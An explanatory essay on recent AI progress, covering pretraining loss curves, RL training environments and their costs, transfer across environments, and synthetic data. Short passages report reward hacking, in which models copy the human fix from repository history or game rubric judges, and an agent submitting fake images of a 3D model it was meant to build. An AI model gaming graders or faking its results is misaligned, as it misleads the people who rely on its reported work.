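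If gw is right, the rate since February is a poor guide to the future, and the average over the whole period is a better one. That average is a fall of a little under 0.06 a year, from 0.99 in late 2022 to 0.76 in about autumn 2026. OpenAI would go from 0.76 to 0.70, where Pachocki's window begins, in about five months at the recent rate, about a year at the average rate, and almost three years at the rate before the bend.

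Extra compute could explain roughly 30% of the fall after GPT-4.5. That model scored about 0.876, and outsiders generally assumed that it used about ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4, so a tenfold increase seems to have lowered the score by about 0.034. At growth of fourfold a year, compute would have risen about tenfold again between GPT-4.5 and autumn 2026, which would account for 0.034 of the further fall of 0.116. This estimate is fragile because it depends on one model, and GPT-4.5 may understate what ten times the compute can do if OpenAI really was struggling with pretraining. Still, at 0.034 per tenfold increase, compute alone would have had to grow more than a thousandfold to explain the whole fall.

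Better algorithms and better data are the obvious candidates for the rest. Raschka mentions decisions as mundane as how much code to include in the training mix. A company can also add text written by other models. AI systems may have helped find the improvements. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that they have done so at Anthropic.

Release dates could also bend the curve with no change in the underlying research. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022 but came out seven months later. If a company holds some models back for months and releases others almost at once, steady progress will look uneven. The Rupture Brief reports that OpenAI also paused the training and evaluation of its strongest models in September 2026, which may have moved some of the latest data points.

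The test itself may also be misleading. Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact, and that OpenAI admits the held-out sample is small. The sample's size is probably less of a problem than its content, which is entirely code. Every model predicts the same text, so an unusually hard file affects all the scores and mostly cancels out of the comparison. But if OpenAI trained its newer models on a larger share of code, they would score better on this test without predicting other text any better.

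A change of tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, may have distorted the flat part of the curve. OpenAI switched to one with a larger vocabulary between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz relays a concern that the published losses may not correct for this. If the old tokenizer splits a text into 1,000 tokens and the new one into 950, each new token carries slightly more information and is harder to predict. A loss of 0.904 per new token is then equivalent to 0.859 per old token. An uncorrected switch would have hidden some progress, and the bend in 2026 would be less sharp than it looks.

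OpenAI could settle much of this with data it must already have. Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training compute. If the 2026 models fall on the older models' trend line, compute explains their gains, and if they fall below it, algorithms or data do. To separate the effects of algorithms and data, OpenAI could train small models with equal compute, changing only the training text in one set and only the method in another. Plotting models by the date their training ended would remove the effect of release schedules, and measuring loss per character on ordinary prose would address the problems with both the code and the tokenizer. Only records of how researchers found each improvement could show how much AI systems contributed, because a better algorithm lowers the loss by the same amount whether a person or an AI discovered it.

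Anthropic's loss curve is some evidence against explanations specific to OpenAI. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the disclosure, describes three unreleased models at the end of the curve, from August, September and November 2026. The November model had a much lower loss than its predecessors and scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's best released model, on overall capability. Two companies with different code, tokenizers and histories are unlikely to have made the same measurement error in the same year. But the sharp drop at Anthropic comes from a single model, and a large training run could cause such a drop without any lasting change in the pace of progress.

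### Separating pretraining from RL

A lower loss makes pretraining a driver only if it accounts for a large share of the gain in capability. On 4 December, Kaplan replied to Pachocki by comparing OpenAI's losses with the models' scores on AECI, Anthropic's internal capability index. This comparison nearly separates the effects of the two stages of training. The figures below come from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, and the last two columns are calculated from them.

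| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI | Loss relative to GPT-4o | AECI relative to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | – | – |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 0 | +15.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | −0.002 | +22 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | −0.028 | +10 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, so pretraining can't account for the 15.5 points between them. Those points came from reasoning training and the longer answers it taught o1 to write. By contrast, OpenAI did not train GPT-4.5 to reason at length, but its loss was 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's and it scored 10 points higher.

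If GPT-4.5's whole gain came from its better base model, then as a crude estimate, a 0.01 fall in loss added about 3.6 points. At that rate, the 0.002 difference in loss between GPT-4o and o3 would account for less than one point of o3's 22-point gain, and RL and inference compute for about 21. The three Claude Sonnet models from 3.5 to 3.7 fit the same pattern, gaining 10 points while loss stayed almost constant.

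The rate of 3.6 points for each 0.01 fall in loss clearly doesn't hold for larger falls. At that rate, a fall of 0.156 a year would add about 56 points a year, more than three times the recent pace of the best reasoning models on Epoch AI's public index. The two indices differ in scale, but surely not by that much. GPT-4.5 came out nine months after GPT-4o and probably had better post-training as well, so the true gain from each 0.01 fall was below 3.6 points from the start. That gain may also shrink as the loss gets lower.

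Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* makes a broader version of the comparison, using 19 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. The models were released between January 2025 and July 2026 and have 8 billion to a trillion parameters. Ivanov measured each base model's loss on text written after it was trained, then fitted a linear formula that predicts a reasoning model's ECI score from its release date and its base model's loss. Among models with equal loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about 52% of that pace (95% range: 35% to 75%) would have continued without any progress in pretraining. Measuring the loss on web text instead of code made little difference, which weakens the worry about OpenAI's test.

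Roughly half of the progress in open models was associated with better pretraining, as estimated by subtraction. This is the best available estimate of pretraining's share, but it may be too low for the leading companies because they can't distill from stronger closed models, as developers of open models can. Such distillation raises scores without lowering the base model's loss.

If pretraining began adding to OpenAI's progress in 2026 while RL continued as before, the company's capability scores should have sped up a second time. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* argues that they have not. The slope of OpenAI's ECI trend roughly doubled once, in 2024, and Anthropic's did so once, in late 2025. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic's doubling came from large-scale RL arriving a year later than at OpenAI. The models with the lowest losses are only a few months old, so a second break at OpenAI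 might not be visible yet. Gains from RL may also have slowed while pretraining made up the difference, in which case pretraining would be a driver again but a capability index alone could not show it.

### Comparing companies

Pachocki published the figures partly to persuade developers to adopt common limits on loss, which they would not cross until they could understand and monitor their models better. Common limits require a measure that is comparable across companies, and loss per token is not. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's tokenizer produces many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two companies' models predict a text equally well, with a total loss of 900, but one company splits the text into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300. The first would report a loss of 0.90 per token and the second 0.69, which is inside the range where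 Pachocki expects transformative abilities. The companies also test on different private code, so only the slopes of their curves can be compared, according to oaoage's account of Kaplan's reply.

Measuring loss per character would remove the effect of the tokenizer, and Ivanov made a correction of this kind. A developer could still evade a limit on loss by raising its model's loss on purpose. Ivanov notes that a model that never writes the letter Z would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text but could be arbitrarily capable. A limit on loss also wouldn't restrict RL, and Kaplan warns that developers would respond by scaling up RL, which might be more dangerous. If Ivanov's estimate carried over to the leading companies, freezing pretraining would only halve the pace of progress.

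## Can more and better training environments carry progress forward?

Developers who scale up RL need more tasks for the model to practise on, as well as more compute. For pretraining, they could use text that was already on the internet, but no comparable stock of tasks with graders existed, so they have had to build one. How much these tasks can add to AI progress depends on how fast developers can build them and on whether practising on them makes a model better at other work.

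### What an environment contains

An RL environment has a starting state, such as a folder of files or a copy of a website, and tools that let a model change that state, for example by running code or clicking buttons. A task adds a prompt that sets an objective and a grader that checks whether the model achieved it. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at environment startups and AI developers for Epoch AI, note that the industry uses these terms loosely. A copy of a spreadsheet program might support hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often has only one.

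In a software-repair task, for example, the starting state is a snapshot of a code repository from when it contained a known bug. The prompt describes the problem, such as a calendar program that puts events on the wrong day when the clocks change. In one attempt, the model searches for the code that handles dates, writes a short script that reproduces the bug, changes two lines, runs the program, finds that the change broke something else, and fixes that too. When the model ends the attempt, the grader checks that the tests that failed because of the bug now pass and that the tests that passed before still pass. The reward is 1 if both conditions hold and 0 otherwise.

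A widely used training algorithm called GRPO then compares many attempts at the same task. If 3 of 64 attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.047 and the standard deviation is 0.211. GRPO subtracts the average from each attempt's reward and divides by the standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, is about 4.5 for a success and −0.22 for a failure. GRPO then adjusts the weights as in the divisibility problem, but in proportion to the advantage, so each success has about 20 times as much influence as each failure.

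### Why long tasks are harder to learn from

Agentic training is RL on tasks like this one, which take many steps with tools. Rewards become rarer as tasks get longer. If a model gets each step right 95% of the time and can't recover from a mistake, it completes a 50-step task in 7.7% of attempts and a 100-step task in 0.6%. In 64 attempts, it will succeed about five times on the shorter task, but it has a 32% chance of succeeding at least once on the longer one.

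Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted tasks that a model solves at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. One suggested mixing tasks with success rates of 0%, 5% and 30%, because some of the tasks the model can't solve at first become learnable as it improves. A developer might drop a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time.

Long attempts also use more compute. Mechanize, a company that builds environments, estimates that developers spend about $2,400 on compute for each task during RL. That is more than most tasks cost to buy, so a developer that buys cheap, faulty tasks may waste more on compute than it saves.

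Another problem is working out which steps deserve credit. GRPO gives every step in an attempt the same advantage, so it reinforces any pointless searching in a successful repair and discourages finding the bug if the repair later fails. These errors tend to average out over many attempts, because useful steps are more common in successes, but this takes more attempts when each one has hundreds of steps.

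Models also learn to game graders, which is called reward hacking. In repair tasks, a model can find the human programmers' fix in the repository's later history and copy it. If the tests pass, the cheating attempt gets the same advantage of 4.5 as an honest repair, and the model becomes more likely to cheat again. Interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as a key mark of quality, and one founder said it takes "many many iterations" to check a task for it. Passing the tests also doesn't show that an honest repair is well designed, because a clumsy patch that passes earns the same reward.

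### Who builds environments, and what do they cost?

*RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), a January 2026 report from the research firm SemiAnalysis, counted more than 35 companies set up to sell environments. Almost all had fewer than 20 employees and at most three customers. Older data suppliers such as Surge and Mercor also sell environments, and AI developers build some of their own. In July, Mercor bought the environment builder Deeptune (Riley, 2026, *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*). Bespoke Labs, another builder, raised $40 million that month from investors including insiders at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta (Dina, 2026, *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*).

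A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, and OpenAI has bought hundreds of them. A detailed copy of a complex product such as Slack can cost around $300,000. Individual tasks usually cost between $200 and $2,000, and exclusive rights cost four or five times as much as shared ones.

The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. At $1,000 per task, $1 billion would buy a million tasks. That sum is still small next to the roughly $19 billion that OpenAI expected to spend on research and development compute in 2026. Spending in China is harder to estimate. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) relays a figure that the six largest Chinese developers pay US data companies about $500 million a year, but that covers data labelling in general.

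Developers rarely say how many tasks they use, but DeepSeek reported using 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, to train its model V3.2.

### Can models build the environments?

Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees said the main obstacle to producing more tasks is maintaining quality. Experts are fairly easy to find, but managing them and checking their work is hard, which gives developers a strong reason to automate.

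Environment builders can turn the history of existing software into coding tasks. Kourabi and Patel describe SWE-rebench, which started with 450,000 proposed code changes on GitHub. A language model worked out how to install each program, and the pipeline then checked that at least one test failed before the human programmers' fix and passed afterwards. Only 21,336 tasks remained, less than 5% of the total. SWE-smith has a model add bugs to working code and keeps those that break at least one test. Private code is also valuable for making tasks, and Kourabi and Patel believe that buyers are acquiring defunct startups just to get their repositories.

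*Agent-World* (2026), by researchers at Renmin University of China and ByteDance, automates most of the work of building environments for a much wider range of subjects. For each subject, an AI agent collects real data from the web into a database. A coding agent writes tools for reading and changing the data, and a model then writes tasks and ways to grade them. The pipeline keeps a task only if an agent solves it at least twice in five tries. It produced 1,978 environments with 19,822 tools.

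That last filter removes many broken tasks, but it also removes any that are too hard for the checking agent. The method is therefore better for helping small models catch up than for advancing the strongest ones. Tasks based on human bug fixes don't have this limit, because a person has already shown that a solution exists.

*Recursive Environment Scaling for General Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) introduces a method that automatically makes existing environments harder. On one set of tasks, this cut Claude Opus 5's success rate from 86.67% to 28.57%. Broken tasks would also lower the score, so the drop alone doesn't show that the new environments are good. Fine-tuning on attempts from the harder environments improved all three models in the experiment, which is more encouraging.

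### Does practice transfer to unfamiliar tasks?

*Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) argues that adding tasks within one environment cannot replace adding environments, because a model trained under one set of rules may perform poorly when the rules change. Researchers test this by varying the number or mix of training environments and measuring performance in other environments.

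*Agent-World* covers the widest range of environment counts. It trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 0, 10, 100, 500, 1,000 and all 1,978 of its environments. The model's average score on four kinds of task from outside benchmarks rose from 18.4% to 38.5%, with smaller gains after 500 environments.

However, the score at zero matches the original model's, while the final model had also learned from 40,000 attempts by a stronger model. The environments therefore don't account for the whole gain. Half of it came from web search, where the score rose from 7% to 47%. Learning to use a search tool properly is useful, but it is a much narrower change than getting better at unfamiliar work in general.

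Smaller experiments mostly show similar results. *EnvFactory* (2026) trained models of three sizes on 50, 75 and 85 generated environments, and scores on a tool-use benchmark rose with each increase. The paper reports diminishing returns because the second increase raised scores less than the first, but it also added only 10 environments, compared with 25. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) found that 20,000 synthetic problems spread across four environments improved a model's mathematics more than 25,000 real coding problems did. The two sets also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of variety. *SPADE* (2026) cites a project that generated 3,255 command-line tasks. Training on more of them brought larger gains, some of which carried over to an independent benchmark.

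The clearest counter-evidence comes from Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), who trained models on image-based tasks in *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling*. A model with 4 billion parameters solved 13.8% of short tasks in unseen environments before training, 17.6% after training on all 200 environments in their collection, and 17.9% after training on a random 30. When the 30 environments were chosen to cover many skills without conflicting with each other, it solved 21.0%.

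Zhu and colleagues held total compute fixed, so each environment in the full set got less than a sixth as much practice as in the sets of 30. A developer with more compute might do better with all 200. Most of the interference disappeared when the researchers converted the same environments from images to text. With text, a model trained on a mixture performed 1.3% worse than models trained separately on each environment, compared with 10.7% worse with images.

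Training in one good environment may also improve a model more than training in many poor ones. Surge, which sells environments, built a simulated customer-support organisation with 23 tools and more than 2,500 records. *EnterpriseGym Corecraft* (Mehta, Ritchie et al., 2026) reports that training in it improved performance on other tasks too. *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes also varying the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools, so that the model doesn't come to depend on a single one.

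Together, these experiments make it likely that variety helps, at least up to a few hundred environments. But the models were small, and many of the tests were fairly similar to the training tasks.

### Will RL have a GPT-3 moment?

*The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, by three founders of Mechanize (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025), makes the most ambitious claim about variety. They expect agents trained with RL across thousands of varied environments to adapt quickly to work they have never practised. They compare this to the change GPT-3 brought to language models. Before GPT-3, developers usually fine-tuned a separate model for each task, but GPT-3 had learned from such a broad body of text that it could often do a new task after seeing a few examples.

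Barnett and colleagues measure the amount of practice by how long the tasks would take a person. DeepSeek-R1 trained on about 600,000 mathematics problems. At five minutes each, that is about six years of continuous work. Scaling up its RL stage a thousandfold, to about the size of a frontier pretraining run, would require about 6,000 years' worth of tasks. They round this up to 10,000 because developers may change how often they reuse each task.

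Six thousand years is about 53 million hours. If the average task takes a person ten hours and costs $1,000, a developer would need about 5.3 million tasks, at a cost of $5.3 billion. The largest companies could afford that, but they would need more than 200 times as many tasks as DeepSeek used for coding. Labour would be a constraint too. In Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, a speaker from one supplier says its experts worked 2.5 million hours in one quarter. At that pace, the supplier would need about five years to build the tasks, if building a task takes as long as doing it.

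Barnett and colleagues propose to avoid most of this work through "replication training", in which a model gets a detailed specification of an existing program and has to write one that behaves identically. The grader compares the two programs' behaviour. There is plenty of software to use for this training. They acknowledge that thorough tests are still difficult to write and that programmers rarely have to make exact copies. They also doubt that such training would be enough to automate all work, because a model could become an excellent programmer without becoming a good manager or planner.

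That concession weakens the analogy with GPT-3. The internet contains text about almost everything people do, whereas replication training covers one type of work and always provides a precise specification. The founder of an environment company also told Barber and Denain that skills from mathematics tasks don't transfer very well. The experiments on transfer don't rule out a GPT-3 moment at a much larger scale, but they don't show that one is approaching.

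### Dwarkesh Patel's dilemma

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel questions whether developers should need all these environments, since people don't need to rehearse with every piece of software they might ever use. He argues that if models will soon learn on the job as people do, there is no point in teaching them to use a browser or Excel beforehand. If they won't, he thinks artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that could fully automate 95% of knowledge work, is not close.

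One reply is that teaching a common skill once is more efficient than having every copy of a model learn it separately. Dwarkesh Patel accepts this for browsers and other common tools, but argues that most jobs depend on skills specific to one workplace. He gives the example of a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a type of immune cell. A developer could train a model to do that, but another laboratory prepares its slides differently, and the biologist has many other small tasks that change from day to day.

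Another reply is that developers only need environments until they have built an automated AI researcher, which could then work out how to make models learn on the job. Dwarkesh Patel finds it implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn could solve a problem that researchers have failed to solve for decades. He adds that automating AI research doesn't require teaching a model to make PowerPoint slides. But developers also need revenue, and customers will pay for models that make slides, so buying environments that teach this skill is weak evidence of when developers expect to automate research.

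A reader's comment under *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* makes a stronger case. AI systems might do enough of the coding and analysis to compress 5 to 15 years of ordinary research into one to three, without having to invent human-like learning on their own. Varied environments might also teach models to handle new situations by taking notes as they work. Or a large group of AI agents might notice which skills they lack, build environments to teach them and retrain the model. The group might need 1,000 times as much experience as a person, but tens of thousands of copies could collect it. The commenter accepts that this wouldn't work for skills that nobody can practise repeatedly, such as winning a war.

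Dwarkesh Patel is right that heavy spending on environments is a sign that models don't yet learn well on the job. Whether this means AGI is distant depends on how long people have to build environments slowly themselves, and *Agent-World* shows that models can already do much of that work. Even if AGI is distant because every new skill has to be taught separately, environments could still drive several more years of progress.

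### Work that is hard to grade

Tests can grade code, but no simple program can measure whether a business plan is sensible or an animation is good. Scale AI's *New Frontier of AI*, the abstract of a conference talk, attributes fast progress in mathematics and coding, and slow progress in areas such as research planning, to this difference.

A common solution is to write a rubric, a list of specific criteria, and have another model judge whether the work meets each one. *Agent-World* does this for about half of its methods of creating tasks, and gives a reward only if the work meets every criterion. Models can game rubrics too, for example by writing a report that mentions every required topic but is wrong about most of them. Scale AI reports that rubrics that change during training, based on comparisons between a model's own answers, work better than fixed ones and reduce reward hacking.

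Even a fairly accurate judge can give poor feedback when good work is rare. Suppose a model does a task well in 5% of attempts, and the judge approves 90% of good work and 10% of bad work. The judge then approves good work in 4.5% of all attempts and bad work in 9.5%, so about two thirds of the rewards go to bad work. RL would mostly reinforce whatever led the judge to approve that bad work.

The Remote Labor Index provides evidence of this weakness in current judges. The Center for AI Safety, which helped create the index, tested whether AI judges could replace human ones. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, judges calibrated on older models overestimated GPT-5.5's success rate almost threefold and Claude Opus 4.8's about 2.5-fold. In one 3D-modelling project, GPT-5.5 submitted fake images of its model. A judge could detect this only by opening the 3D file and inspecting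 the shape, which requires many of the same skills as the project itself.

### The rise on the Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, October 2025) tests AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The median project took a person 11.5 hours. Human judges compare an agent's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

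The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects at launch. Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1% in July 2026, and Anthropic's November announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, gives 41.3% for Fable 5.2. Many of these projects are hard for a program to grade, so the rise is good evidence that progress has spread beyond mathematics and coding.

This progress does not extend to all professional work. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that the best models met about 65% of the criteria on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models, including Fable 5.2, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

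Agentic training may well have caused much of the rise on the index, but we can't tell how much from the scores, because the test setup and the base models also changed. The July tests used a new harness in which a second agent inspected the work like a demanding client and sent it back for changes. The Center for AI Safety said this turned extra spending into better results. Fable 5 could spend up to $150 per project, while the other models could spend up to $50, and every agent had 24 hours, a powerful AI chip and tools for operating a computer. Base models also improved in 2026, as the falling pretraining losses show.

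Running an older model in the new harness, with the same budget, would show how much of the gain came from the harness. To isolate the effect of agentic training, a developer would have to train two copies of the same base model, one with agentic tasks and one without, and give both the same projects.

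## Can synthetic data replace scarce human data?

Models can write text for pretraining as well as tasks for RL. Synthetic data is training data that a model has written or rewritten. Developers want it because their compute is growing much faster than the supply of human text. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha et al., 2025) estimates that web text grows by 3% a year, while pretraining compute grows fourfold.

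### How much human text is left?

The standard estimate comes from Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?* (June 2024), which puts the stock of usable public text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. It gives an 80% chance that developers will start using the whole stock between 2026 and 2032. These dates are still cited. 姚 (2026) uses them in *大模型竞争进入下半场*, a Chinese newspaper article from October, and so does the AI Index Report 2026, according to Data Stewards' *AI Summer, Data Winter*.

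The underlying paper, which has the same title (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, later revised), estimates that the indexed web holds 510 trillion tokens, based on the size of Google's index and the average length of a web page. Only 10% to 40% of that is good enough for training, but using the same text several times can have the effect of perhaps three to five times as much text. If 15% is usable and repetition multiplies its effect by four, the effective stock is 306 trillion tokens. The largest training sets held about 10 trillion tokens in 2024 and had been growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, they would reach 300 trillion in 2028.

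The amount of human text available probably didn't limit most models in 2026. Under the usual rule for getting the most from a given amount of compute, a developer trains on about 20 tokens per parameter, and each token takes about six operations per parameter. A training run of 10^26 operations, more than most of the Claude models released in 2026 used, needs about 18 trillion tokens under this rule. Developers often train smaller models on more text because small models are cheaper to run. But even with ten times as many tokens per parameter, the same run needs only 58 trillion tokens.

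Good text is scarcer than text in general. According to AGI-Signal's *AI公司，批量抢购旧书* (July 2026), AI companies were buying used books in orders of 1,000 to a million. A million books of 100,000 words each would contain about 125 billion tokens in total, less than 1% of what a large model trains on, so these companies must be buying them mainly for quality. Some languages also have much less text than others. Chinese makes up only 1.3% of web content, according to Stan's *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (2026).

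### Four ways to make synthetic data

The most common way to make synthetic data for pretraining is to rephrase existing documents. The Chinese company Moonshot AI describes its procedure in *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025). It splits a long document into short passages, and a model rewrites them in order, with the surrounding text as context. The company then joins the rewritten passages and checks that the result means the same as the original. Varying the prompt changes the style, so one encyclopedia article can become a conversation, a summary and a set of questions and answers.

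A model can also write new textbooks or problems. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) took random keywords from web pages and asked a 7-billion-parameter model to write textbook chapters on them, with definitions, examples and exercises. Both the facts and the mistakes in such a chapter come from the model's weights.

The third method begins like reasoning training, with many attempts at each problem and a program that checks the answers. But the developer then discards the failures and trains the model to predict the correct solutions token by token, as in pretraining. Choosing the problems takes a lot of compute too. Patel and AJ (2025) note in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* that one RL stage of Alibaba's Qwen model used fewer than 4,000 problems, but each had to be new to the model and as hard as possible while still within its reach.

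The fourth method is distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher model. The student can train on text that the teacher generates, or on the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next token. The probabilities contain more information, because text shows only which token came next, not which others were plausible.

The company with the best model has no stronger model to learn from, but it can still combine specialist models into one. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, Moonshot trained nine teacher models, covering three domains at three levels of reasoning effort, and distilled them into a single model.

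### Does rewriting beat repetition?

Moonshot compared rewriting with repetition on an early version of Kimi K2, using encyclopedia text and a test of factual questions. After ten passes over the original text, the model answered 23.76% of the questions correctly. Ten passes over a single rewritten version gave 27.39%, and one pass over each of ten different versions gave 28.94%. Rewriting the text once therefore produced about 70% of the total gain. In the actual training run, Moonshot rewrote each collection of documents at most twice.

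*BeyondWeb* tested whether synthetic text can make up for a shortage. *BeyondWeb* (DatologyAI, 2025) gave a model with 1 billion parameters the same budget of 20 billion tokens in each case and averaged its scores on 14 benchmarks:

| Training text | Average score |
|---|---|
| 10 billion tokens of web text, seen twice | 45.5% |
| 20 billion tokens of fresh web text | 46.2% |
| Web text plus a model's continuations of it | 46.2% |
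| Web text plus BeyondWeb's rewritten text | 50.4% |

DatologyAI, which sells data curation, concludes that good synthetic data can break through the "data wall", but a shortage of text barely limited the model in this test. Doubling the amount of fresh text added only 0.7 points, so the other 4.2 points gained with synthetic data must have come from something besides replacing missing text. One candidate is format, since less than 2.7% of web text is conversational, while benchmarks consist largely of questions. Another is knowledge that the rewriting model learned from its own, much larger training set. DatologyAI raises that possibility for the continuations, and it applies to the rewritten text too.

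Yu and Xiong (2026), in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, created a more severe shortage by giving each model a tenth of the text that the usual rule recommends and repeating it until the model stopped improving. They then used RL to train a small rewriting model, rewarding it for good writing, staying faithful to the source and covering material the main model had not yet learned. Whenever the main model stopped improving again, they updated the rewriter and produced new versions of the text.

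A 2-billion-parameter model trained only on repetitions of 4 billion tokens of human text reached an average score of 54.5%. Adding rewritten versions of that text raised the score to 58.6%, above the 57.8% that the model reached on 70 billion tokens of fresh human text. Across the three model sizes, rewriting made the same human text worth 3.4 to 5.2 times as much as repetition did. Fresh text still did better on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage, where the 2-billion-parameter model scored 56.5% with fresh text and 53.9% with rewritten text. Rewriting seems to help a model more with answering questions than with predicting how ordinary text continues.

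The proportion of synthetic text matters as well. Kang and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters. With large amounts of data, a mixture of one third rephrased text and two thirds web text reached a given loss 5 to 10 times faster than web text alone. Rephrased text alone was no faster than web text, and synthetic textbooks alone were clearly worse. A likely reason is that the synthetic sets had narrower coverage, since the web text contained a wider range of words than any of them.

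A leading developer would probably see a smaller speed-up than 5 to 10 times, because Kang and colleagues compared the mixtures with unfiltered web text, and every serious developer filters. But filtering doesn't remove the whole benefit. In another of DatologyAI's experiments, adding rewritten text to filtered web text raised the score from 45.5% to 49.2%.

### Getting more from the same text

Kim and colleagues tried an alternative to synthetic text. They limited the training data to 200 million tokens but set no limit on compute. Repeating the data eventually made the model worse on new text, because it began to memorise its training set. They found the largest models needed about 30 times the usual weight decay, a penalty that keeps a network's weights small and so discourages memorisation. They also trained several models separately and averaged their predictions.

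The standard method would need an estimated 5.17 times as much data to match this combination. Running many models at once takes a lot of compute, but distilling eight of them into one kept 83% of the benefit from averaging. The distilled model was better than any of the eight alone, so distillation can help even without a stronger teacher.

The experiment used less than 1/70,000 of the 15.5 trillion tokens used to train Kimi K2, and Kim and colleagues extrapolated to larger amounts. If either this method or rewriting did produce a fivefold gain at full scale, it would postpone the shortage by about 1.8 years, the time it takes training sets to grow fivefold when they grow 2.4-fold a year. A developer could combine the two methods, but their benefits may overlap.

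### Model collapse

Many people doubted that synthetic data could work at all, because models tend to get worse when each generation trains on the output of the last. Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated this "model collapse" in *Nature* in 2024, as The AI Downside's *Model Collapse* (2026) recounts. Rare material disappears first, and the output becomes blander.

Suppose a set of 1,000 sentences contains 100 rare topics, each in a single sentence, while the rest are about common topics. A model learns these frequencies perfectly and writes 1,000 new sentences. Each rare topic has a 0.999^1,000, or 37%, chance of appearing in none of them, so about 37 of the 100 topics disappear. If each new model trains only on its predecessor's sentences, lost topics can't return, and about 53 are gone after two rounds and 84 after ten, even though every model learns the frequencies in its training data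 perfectly.

Now suppose the developer adds the original 1,000 sentences to the training set in every round. Each rare topic then makes up at least one sentence in 2,000, so it can't disappear, however many rounds follow. *The internet is full of AI slop* (Caswell, 2026) describes later research suggesting that even tiny amounts of human data may be enough to prevent collapse.

The pretraining experiments are broadly consistent with this. Kang and colleagues saw no sign of collapse with rephrased text, but mixtures containing generated textbooks did show some of the predicted patterns. But they tested only one round of training on synthetic data. Yu and Xiong found that an untrained rewriter produced text that was too predictable and lacked the unusual passages of the original. When it turned documents into questions and answers, only 34.8% of the results were faithful to the source, compared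 with 96.1% after the rewriter was trained.

Collapse is therefore mainly a risk for developers who collect web text carelessly. According to The AI Downside, Pew found signs of AI writing on over a third of the pages added to the web since ChatGPT's release. Developers can keep their older collections, but these contain nothing about recent events, so they will need to find human writing among newer pages.

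### Where does new information come from?

A model's output depends only on its weights, its prompt and chance, so training another model on that output can't add facts about the world that weren't already in one of them. In the earlier divisibility problem, the model gave the correct answer, 533, in 5 of 100 attempts. Training it on all 100 would leave it right about 5% of the time, while training it on only the 5 correct ones would make it right much more often. That improvement comes from the checker, which identified the 95 wrong answers.

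A model can also use compute to produce text that nobody has written before, by searching and checking its results. For example, the axioms of mathematics already imply every proof that follows from them, but finding a particular proof may take millions of attempts. Tools and environments bring in information from outside the model. Running a program shows what it does, and a web search can find documents written after the model's training. *Kimi k1.5* (Kimi Team, 2025) argues that the available data limits pretraining, but that with RL a model can enlarge its own training data by exploring with rewards.

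Human experts are another source. 姚 describes how the data company Snorkel AI worked with the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center to identify patients with a certain type of tumour. Specialists wrote eight rules for classifying medical records and refined them against 3,200 records that experts had labelled by hand. Software can apply such rules to any number of records, but the medical knowledge still comes from people.

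Faithfully rephrasing documents helps because a model doesn't learn everything in a document from one training pass, and seeing the same fact in several forms makes it easier to learn. Since rephrasing adds no facts, the benefit must end once the model has learned what the documents contain.

### Is synthetic data "a big mistake"?

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, and Khurram Javed, his co-founder at the company Oak Lab, call synthetic data "a big mistake" in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. Their "big world hypothesis" is that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent must constantly update its approximations from its own experience. On this view, synthetic data teaches a model another model's simplified picture of the world.

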